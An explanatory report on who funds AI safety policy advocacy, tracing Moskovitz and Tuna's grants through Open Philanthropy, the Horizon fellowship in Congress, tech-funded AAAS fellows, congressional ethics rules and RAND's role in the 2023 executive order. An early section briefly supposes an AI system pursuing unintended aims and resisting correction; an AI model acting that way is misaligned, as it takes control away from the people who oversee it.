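# Philanthropic funding of AI safety policy advocacy: who pays, what was reported, and what it shows

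## Who pays for AI safety policy work, and how does the money reach policymakers?

A small number of private donors fund people who want governments to guard against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The best-known donors made their fortunes in technology. The largest are Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation's advisers began funding the field in 2015, when it was very small, and the couple's money now pays for research, think-tank papers and the training of people who go on to work in government. In 2023 and 2024 reporters traced some of it to US Senate offices and federal agencies. A dispute followed over whether the donors were buying influence over policy or paying for expertise that government lacked.

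### What the advocates ask for

AI safety advocates start from a concern about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI will help cause mass casualties or a comparable disaster. Existential risk is the subset that threatens human extinction or permanent ruin. Such a disaster could happen if someone used an AI system to design a pathogen or attack critical computer networks, or if a system pursued aims its developers never intended and resisted correction.

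Their requests to governments vary a good deal. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found some groups pressing for limits on the development of advanced models and others for tighter controls on semiconductor exports to China. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor, wants to support efforts towards data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches.

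Other researchers and campaigners concentrate on harm that AI already does, such as hiring software that discriminates, facial recognition that misidentifies people, and training sets that sweep up personal data. Both camps tend to support outside testing, but their concerns rest on different kinds of evidence. A regulator who suspects a lending model of bias can examine the loans it refused, but preventing a catastrophe means acting on a forecast before the first case. Forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, which is one reason people so often ask who paid for them. Matsakis argued that there are good reasons not to make AI's displacement of humans the main focus of policy, and that lawmakers should hear from people outside this circle.

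The donors' own advisers have had doubts about regulation too. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy, which picks most of the couple's grants, left open whether tighter rules in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by favouring development in states with lower safety standards.

### The donors and effective altruism

Most of this giving has roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that took shape around Oxford and Silicon Valley in the 2010s. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and effort do the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes EA as a philanthropic and social movement that values empiricism and impartiality. Transformer discloses there that its own main funder is Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker. Early effective altruists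 mostly backed work on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare, where the good done per dollar is easier to estimate.

The couple's step from malaria to AI rests on three tests that their advisers apply to any cause: how many individuals it affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much extra funding would help. AI risk scored high on the first two. Alexander Berger, who runs the couple's grantmaker, explained the reasoning to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". People who accept multiplying a small probability by a large outcome can rank a speculative danger above a certain one, but those who distrust the method because nobody can measure the probability will find the programme odd. Berger also told Smith that the EA label now carries "a lot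 of baggage", though his organisation still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple, launched a private foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Instead of hiring staff, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell on a joint research project. The project was named Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It said the new name signals that it now wants to direct money for many donors (Coefficient Giving 2025). Throughout these changes, Good Ventures has held the money and paid it out, while Coefficient has researched causes and recommended grants.

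Estimates of the couple's giving vary by source and date. A Forbes India profile from late 2025 put it at more than $4 billion in total, including more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. It reported that Good Ventures still held about $10 billion and Moskovitz himself $11 billion. In an interview with Tuna, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* gives a later total of more than $5 billion. Smith's September 2026 figure is $7 billion, but it covers everything the organisation has given away, including other donors' money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion directed in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

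Global health has taken the largest share so far. AI is catching up quickly:

- By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis.
- For 2024, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations).
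- Technical safety research alone went from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, by the CEO's letter.
- For 2026, a member of Coefficient's staff expected "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" in AI grants from Good Ventures, in the May 2026 recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

If that last forecast holds, roughly half of the $2 billion that Coefficient is on track to give this year will go to AI. None of these figures separates out policy work, and much of the money funds laboratory research that doesn't involve legislators, so the totals don't measure lobbying spending.

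**Jaan Tallinn** gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019. The fund gave about $34 million in 2025, about 86 percent of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. It has little permanent infrastructure and recruits people who know the field to review applications for a month or two and recommend grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has served as a recommender, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he worked well over the required hours but still had no time to investigate every promising applicant seriously, so he relied on heuristics.

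**The Future of Life Institute**, a California nonprofit, receives and gives money and campaigns in its own name. Moskovitz and Tuna gave it $1 million about a decade ago. The largest gift it has received came in 2021, in cryptocurrency, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent backer of effective altruism, set up the **FTX Future Fund** in February 2022 with money from his crypto exchange, FTX. The fund ended that November, when the exchange failed.

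### The routes into policy

US rules on disclosure and political spending depend on the type of organization that spends the money. A private foundation such as Good Ventures must file a public tax return that lists its grants. It may not back candidates, and it pays a penalty tax if it earmarks money for lobbying, though it may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. The couple behind Good Ventures also give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a larger charity. The charity reports the grants it makes from these accounts, but its filings do not show which donor each grant came from.

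Research grants are the most common route. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for its work on AI policy. Notices beside it record $358,850 to the Forecasting Research Institute for one defined project and $2.5 million to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, for general support. The funder and recipient agree on the purpose of a project grant in advance, while the recipient's managers decide how to spend general support. A recent call for AI governance proposals, *Request for Proposals*, mentions typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so a small organisation will soon have to apply again.

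According to the recruiting post, Coefficient's investigators give proposals "some creative steering and reshaping", and increasingly identify a gap, recruit a founder and help to set up an organisation to fill it. A funder has much more influence over a group it conceived than over one that already existed. In the letter, the CEO warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

Disclosure of research grants is decent but patchy. Coefficient publishes a grants database. The bulletin's compiler counted about $400 million of AI grants there for 2025 but could not tell how much went unlisted. Charities that receive grants have no duty to name their donors publicly. Money can also pass through a second organisation. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance, funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a new think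 tank.

*Discretionary gifts* let the head of an institution decide how to spend the money. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND money for its president to use as he saw fit. The foundation's return shows the gift and its size, but not how the president spends it. Much of the donor's control lies in choosing someone whose judgement the donor already trusts. In an extreme case, anonymous benefactors support Mowshowitz's writing with essentially no conditions. He writes that they offer opinions when they talk, but "they never try to influence my decisions". That may well be true, but readers can't check it because they don't know who the benefactors are, and private gifts to an individual need not appear in any public filing.

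*Fellowships* fund people to work in a host office. The fellowship organisation selects and pays the fellows, and the office directs their work. The organisation files a tax return, but bills and hearing memos don't record who paid the staff who worked on them.

*Public letters* are cheap by comparison, because donors pay for the staff who draft the text and gather signatures, but not for the signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published one calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers choose the wording, so signatories decide only whether to sign. No law requires organisers or signatories to disclose funding.

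*Registered lobbying* has the most detailed paperwork. A lobbyist who crosses certain thresholds of time and money must register with Congress, name the client, and report the issues and spending each quarter. The client decides what to ask for. The filing names an outside funder only if it contributes above a set amount and takes an active part in planning or supervising the lobbying, so ordinary donors are not listed. The Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist in autumn 2023. Much contact with policymakers happens before anyone registers. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which was new that year, told Matsakis that it had met two dozen lawmakers while it was still planning to begin formal lobbying.

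*501(c)(4) groups*, named after a section of the US tax code, may lobby without limit and do some election work. Their boards decide how to spend the money. They need not disclose their donors, so the public learns only what they volunteer. Eric Gastfriend, a co-founder of one such group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Matsakis in 2023 that he was funding it entirely himself.

*Super PACs* are political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Their managers choose the races and the advertisements. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, which makes them more transparent than a 501(c)(4), but a reported donor can itself be a 501(c)(4), so the original source of the money can stay hidden. Because a charitable foundation may not pay for electioneering, wealthy supporters have to fund super PACs with their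 own money or through some other entity.

### One dollar, from Moskovitz to a Senate office

When Moskovitz gives money to Good Ventures, he cannot take it back and the foundation must use it for charitable purposes, but he keeps nearly all his say over where it goes. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists a board of three: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital.

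The money then stays where it is until Coefficient recommends a grant. Tuna also chairs Coefficient, and she and Berger hold a weekly walking meeting on strategy and the pace of giving. The couple can refuse a recommendation, but the specialists they hired have greatly influenced what they want to fund. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for years she cared most about global health, and that she came to see AI as urgent by watching the technology advance and by "trusting the colleagues who were closest to it". Berger told Smith that he too was something of a sceptic at first.

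If Coefficient recommends a grant to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, the funder can set the grant's size, purpose and length, and can decline to renew it. The renewal decision gives the funder more influence if Horizon has few other sources of money. By then the funder has already made its most important choice, which is to pay for this programme rather than one that places specialists in, say, housing or labour law. Tuna lists a "talent pipeline" of people working on AI safety and governance, including in government, as one of three aims of Coefficient's AI work.

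Horizon puts the money toward fellows' stipends. It chooses the fellows, who have no contract with Moskovitz and may never have met anyone from Coefficient. Fellows still have an indirect incentive to please the donors, who also fund many of the think-tank and research jobs that fellows might want next. An ambitious fellow can work this out without being told. The stipend alone does not show whether this incentive changes what fellows write.

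A donor-funded fellow gives a Senate office staff time that the senator's budget did not have to cover. The senator and senior staff assign the fellow's tasks and can rewrite or discard the drafts. The grant terms do not govern that work, and the donor cannot choose the bill, the amendment or the vote. But an office with a tight budget will tend to have specialists on the subjects that outside donors are willing to fund, and on AI those donors have often been Moskovitz and Tuna.

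## What did reporters find about donor-funded AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies?

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico on 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon (2023) counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute. The fellows worked in Congress, in federal agencies and at think tanks, and Bordelon named many of the offices that had taken them.

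### Where the fellows worked

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at think tanks including RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort of fellows.

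Lazzaro (2023) told readers of Fortune's AI newsletter a few days later that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. That is only partly right, because Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, including the biography that mentioned the OpenAI job. The funding was harder to trace. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

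Some fellows had little to do with AI bills. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. The Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee later hired full-time, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a semiconductor law that includes some AI research provisions. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one member of the first cohort helped to run the health department's free COVID home-test programme (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). That leaves four congressional hosts in Bordelon's article whose fellows worked mainly on AI: Heinrich, Rounds, Blumenthal and the House Science Committee.

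Photographs show the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices at a September 2023 forum, closed to the press, where senators met technology chief executives and AI researchers. Open Philanthropy's web page on the fellowship listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among the duties. Bordelon did not publish anything a fellow had drafted.

### From access to agenda

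More broadly, Bordelon claimed that the network was pushing Washington to put an AI apocalypse ahead of other worries. Much of the argument came from two computer scientists, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The argument is that few congressional staff understand the technology, so newcomers who do will have influence. A donor particularly interested in long-term danger pays for many of the newcomers who work on AI, so members hear a great deal about that danger. Congress also has a short attention span for technology, and Venkatasubramanian feared that it would legislate once and move on without addressing the bias, misinformation and privacy problems that existing systems cause.

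Nobody in the dispute denies the shortage of expertise, and the donor's interest is documented. It is harder to show that the fellows steered the agenda, because an office that already plans to write an AI bill is the most likely to want an AI fellow. Heinrich, Rounds and Young led on AI for Schumer, which would explain why they took specialists, whether or not the specialists then changed the senators' minds. Horizon does not assign fellows to offices. After about ten weeks of part-time training, fellows talk to possible hosts, and Horizon pays for the placement if both sides want it. A critic would need to show that an office's priorities changed after the fellow arrived, and neither Raji nor Venkatasubramanian offered an example.

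Zwetsloot and Levine both said that their organisations do not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a Google document that gives the critics stronger evidence. Open Philanthropy had last updated it in August 2022, and it described the programme as open to people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. According to the document, the programme also valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023 the wording about shared interests was missing from Horizon's page on the fellowship.

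The document doesn't show that either man lied, because someone can be interested in catastrophic risk without believing that catastrophe is likely. But it does weaken the defence. People who choose to spend a year or two on a subject usually think it matters, and an advertisement that mentions catastrophic risk will attract more people who worry about it than people who think it a distraction. A programme can influence who applies in this way without asking any applicant what they believe. Nobody has published a survey of the fellows' views, so the size of this effect in 2022 is unknown.

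The fellows' work since then has been mixed. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that they had worked on auditing AI tools for equity (close to Raji's concerns), technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

### Conflict of interest: the charges and the replies

Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. He said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which their backers could conceivably gain. He was referring to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and he described the fellowship as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress. That description overstates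 the companies' role, because a foundation with links to them paid the fellows, and the companies did not. Levine called it "misguided" to think that the funders or their grantees had financial motives.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that putting Horizon between the donor and the office looked like an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC setting up an ostensibly independent foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign-policy experts.

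Horizon and Open Philanthropy give similar accounts of the fellowship's origin. They say that Zwetsloot had no experience of running a nonprofit and no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship while he ran it as a consultant, and that he planned from the start to move it into a separate organisation. Levine said that even in that period Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns away donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

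None of this fully answers Skaggs's point. A senator's colleagues, or a lobbyist in a meeting, can't take a donor's influence into account if they have never heard of the donor, however well the donor behaves. Horizon could have answered him easily by publishing how much each donor gave.

Heinrich's spokesperson replied that the senator decides policy and that the fellow always works under senior aides. The House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Blumenthal's office said that he makes his own decisions, but would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. This supervision is a real check on what an office will endorse, but a weaker one on technical claims. Offices usually want fellows because they lack technical expertise, so if a fellow says a certain kind of model is dangerous, the legislative director may have nobody else in the office to ask.

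### The fellows that AI companies helped to pay for

Seven weeks later the same reporter found a second group of fellows, funded partly by the companies that Congress was considering regulating. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) describes six "rapid response" AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed that October. AAAS has run science fellowships in government for 50 years and had more than 270 fellows in Congress and the agencies in 2023. The federal government, science foundations and nonprofits pay for nearly all of that programme, but AAAS said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided roughly 35 percent of the money for the AI cohort.

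The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023 he told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that the next regular class of fellows would arrive only in September 2024, too late for the debate on AI legislation. Parikh agreed, and the programme was running within about two months. Mundie wrote to friends who ran technology companies asking for money and gave a small amount himself. He said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf. Google and OpenAI had never given to AAAS before.

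The six fellows went to Heinrich, Rounds, the Democrats Ron Wyden and Mark Kelly, the Republican Bill Cassidy and the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds therefore had one fellow from each programme at the same time. Five of the six had doctorates, and two had worked for big technology companies.

AAAS defended the arrangement in almost the same words as Horizon, saying that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows were placed. The companies said the same. Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, promised through a spokesperson to stand up to special interests. Stretton was still unconvinced, as he had been in October, and said most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

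Horizon helped fund the cohort. It gave AAAS $150,000 in what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds", because Capitol Hill urgently needed people who understood AI. AAAS did not give Bordelon a total budget. At the $105,000 base salary Horizon pays most of its own fellows, six salaries would come to $630,000 a year, and Horizon's gift would have covered nearly a quarter of that.

The two programmes put outsiders in the same kinds of office under the same safeguards, but their donors wanted different things. The five companies sell AI systems or the chips and computing that run them, and a badly drafted law could cost them a great deal. Open Philanthropy's stated purpose was to prevent catastrophe. It is disputed whether its funders also stood to profit from the licensing rules that some of their grantees favoured, but they did not depend on AI sales as Nvidia or OpenAI did. Because the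 safeguards were the same, anyone who objects to only one programme has to argue from the donors' motives.

TechCongress, a third programme, tries to avoid the problem through its choice of donors and fellows. Its founder, Travis Moore, was legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman when he had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By 2023 it had been an independent nonprofit for two years, refusing corporate money and taking grants from philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. It had placed nearly 100 fellows since 2016.

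Moore also treats an applicant who wants to work only on AI, or only on cryptocurrency, as a "red flag". This rule probably limits donors' influence more than the ban on corporate money does, since a donor interested in one subject gets little from a programme that won't specialise in it. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from financial records, lists $240,000 from Horizon to the TechCongress Foundation, presumably the same organisation as TechCongress. Horizon is a charity, so the gift does not breach the ban.

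### What the law allows

Bordelon wrote in October that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The text of the Act, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, supports his claim about federal agencies. An outside organisation may assign an employee to an agency for up to two years, and the agency head may extend that by up to two more. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is offering advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments, and Horizon could fit that description.

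The Act's definition of "Federal agency" includes the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and several other legislative-branch bodies, but it does not mention the committees or the offices of senators and representatives. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, may add "similar agencies", but a senator's office has little in common with the Library of Congress. Unless the personnel office has interpreted "similar" very broadly, fellows on Capitol Hill work under House and Senate ethics rules, and Politico's sentence is wrong about them.

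In 1977 a commission concluded that no corporation, businessman or other private party should pay for the House's official business. The House adopted a rule against private support, which its ethics committee extended from money to free labour. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) exempts fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the programmes that supply them.

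A House fellow may not take on duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with. In the manual's example, a pharmaceutical company keeps paying a scientist while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. The example is looser than the rule because it restricts only work with direct benefits. The manual tells paid fellows to follow the rules for House employees, but it also says the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ.

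The Senate's rule also covers the funders behind the organisation that pays a fellow. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. Fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict. The supervising senator judges whether the programme is mainly educational.

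In 2023, five companies from one industry paid about 35 percent of the cost of the AAAS cohort, so if "primarily" means more than half, the rule did not apply to those fellows. Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's whole first cohort, so Moskovitz and Tuna's funding comes closer to meeting the test than Microsoft's does. The rule may not apply to Horizon's fellows either, because a foundation is not obviously a company, an individual or an industry. It also depends on what counts as an "interest". If the word covers only money, the answer depends on the couple's investments. If it covers any cause a donor cares about, a fellow funded by a cancer charity could not work on cancer. Stretton seems to favour something close to the broad reading, but he did not cite a ruling against Horizon, and Bordelon reported none.

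The educational test raises a harder problem for every programme, including TechCongress. Supporters say outside fellows provide expertise that Congress lacks, but the House exception is for programmes that primarily benefit the fellow "as opposed to primarily benefiting the Member or office", and the Senate makes the same distinction. As an office depends more on its fellow for expert work, the policy case for the fellowship gets stronger but the legal case gets weaker. In practice, each senator applies the test to his or her own office, and a senator who is pleased with a fellow has little reason to decide that the fellowship fails it.

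According to POGO, a Senate supervisor must tell the Ethics Committee who pays a fellow and how much, but the House has no such requirement. POGO read 630 further Senate filings, most from 2016 to 2018, and still found potential conflicts of interest. A form that lists Horizon as the source of a fellow's salary would presumably satisfy the Senate rule without mentioning Moskovitz, so it would not have given Skaggs the disclosure he wanted.

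### Horizon since 2023

Some of the funding figures that Levine and Zwetsloot withheld have since become public. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which summarises tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent of the total, in a single grant in 2023. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million, but both manage donor-advised funds, so the original donors are unknown. If Moskovitz and Tuna were also behind all the money from these two intermediaries, the share would rise to 86 percent, though nothing shows that they were.

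The 2023 grant was more than four times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. With that much money, Horizon depends less on its next renewal and is more independent from day to day, but it also owes much of its growth to one couple. Its other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship has grown several times over. In a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and would place another 35 that year, its largest cohort. When the total was a little over 50, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge said in its recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. But it thought it was too early to judge the fellowship's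 effect on careers, and it relied on interviews with fellows and others in the policy world, with no comparison group. People who give up a technology salary for $105,000 a year in Washington may well have stayed in policy anyway. TechCongress has a lower retention figure, though it counts only those who stay in Congress. Two-thirds of its fellows want to stay there, and just under a third do.

The Washington Examiner renewed the criticism in 2025 with *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One of its complaints was that when fellows become permanent staff, they are paid by the public, and the donor's choice of whom to train still has an effect after the grant ends. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to call the programme partisan. It also raised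 a new subject, export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on "supporting export controls", by Horizon's own account, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

The Examiner's main example was Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. The Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon replied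 that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". The article reuses Stretton's 2023 quotation from earlier reporting and repeats the mistake about the 1970 Act.

### Did a fellow change a bill?

The Banks case is the closest anyone has come to tying a Horizon fellow to a particular bill, and the link is based on timing. Horizon's donors support export controls, and Senator Banks proposed one after a Horizon fellow joined his office. But national-security conservatives also support them, as the Examiner acknowledged, so the bill is about what one would expect from a Republican hawk without a fellow.

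Better evidence of a fellow's influence would include an early draft of a bill with a clause that the fellow added and the senator had not asked for, a former colleague's account of an argument that the fellow won, or a clause that matched a donor-funded think tank's proposal and came in through the fellow. The closest thing in Bordelon's reporting is an email from a RAND scientist who had circulated a licensing proposal to Hill staff, but Bordelon did not connect it to any Horizon fellow's work. Even with drafts, influence would be hard to trace in Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, because a shift in either could be partly due to the Horizon fellow, the AAAS fellow or neither.

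A researcher could also compare offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one and didn't get one. Some of the latter must exist, because fellows and hosts interview each other. If the two groups had looked alike beforehand, and the offices with fellows went on to sponsor more bills on catastrophic risk, the fellows would be the likely cause. The Examiner counted 15 fellows in congressional offices, so the comparison would detect only a large effect. Neither Bordelon nor the Examiner attempted it, and Horizon has not published the necessary list of unsuccessful hosts.

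There is good evidence that fellows were close to AI legislation, but so far none that any of them changed the text of a bill. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because congressional offices draft in private and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover them. The act does cover executive agencies, so a reporter could request what the Commerce Department's fellow wrote about export controls.

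### Congress's own experts

Zwetsloot and his critics both say the demand for fellows comes from Congress's lack of technical staff. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced about 750 reports for its committees over 23 years. In 2023 Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

Congress still lacks enough AI expertise of its own, judging by *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article in Transformer. Transformer's main funder is also Horizon's largest known donor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, called the team "better than nothing" but no replacement for the old Office of Technology Assessment. That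 office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, thinks an equivalent would now cost about $100 million.

Money is not the only obstacle to adding congressional staff. Kosar said that voters tend to assume Congress already has too many, so few members will argue for more. He broadly supports outside fellowships, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but he warned Bordelon in 2023 that most fellows leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. Graves's own organisation now trains congressional and administration staff through a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Horizon has advertised for another cohort, to start work by August 2027.

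## Did a donor-funded think tank shape the 2023 US executive order on AI?

Staff at RAND, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy gave at least $26 million in 2023, helped the White House prepare the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October that year. RAND has disputed how much it contributed but not that it did, so the evidence of influence is stronger than for any congressional fellow. It is still weaker than some critics have claimed. The order was much milder than what RAND's witness had asked Congress for six weeks earlier.

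### The gifts and the licensing proposal

Before joining RAND, chief executive Jason Matheny oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. He had earlier been the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid to launch. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) cites his work at CSET and in the White House as a reason for the gift. Matheny used the money to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund.

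A second gift, for biosecurity, followed in May. Politico put it at $10 million, while Open Philanthropy lists a biosecurity gift to RAND of $14 million, presumably the same one after an increase. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024) lists a further $2.5 million in April 2024. Published totals differ because they include different gifts. Politico's "more than $15 million" covers the April and May gifts, and the $16 million that Senator Ted Cruz later cited covers those from April and October.

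On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off ...". RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said this was because the plan was not yet final.

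The first gift is very unlikely to have prompted the plan, although it came in the same month as the email and the timing looks bad. The plan was detailed and 40 staffers had already seen it by 19 April, so it must have been under way for some time. More likely, Open Philanthropy was paying people who already wanted roughly what it wanted. Alstott's request for secrecy is harder to defend. He could have marked the document as a draft and still let people who disagreed with licensing read it at the same time as congressional staff.

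Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on 19 September 2023. The hearing record lists three witnesses, and two of them, Alstott and CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, worked at institutions that Open Philanthropy funded (U.S. Senate, 2023). In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told the senators that existing AI models could already help non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND researchers later ran experiments on this claim. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

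### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the order. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised that reporting in a letter to Matheny that the committee published the following September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, RAND's senior information scientist and several colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on Section 4, which covers safety and security. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

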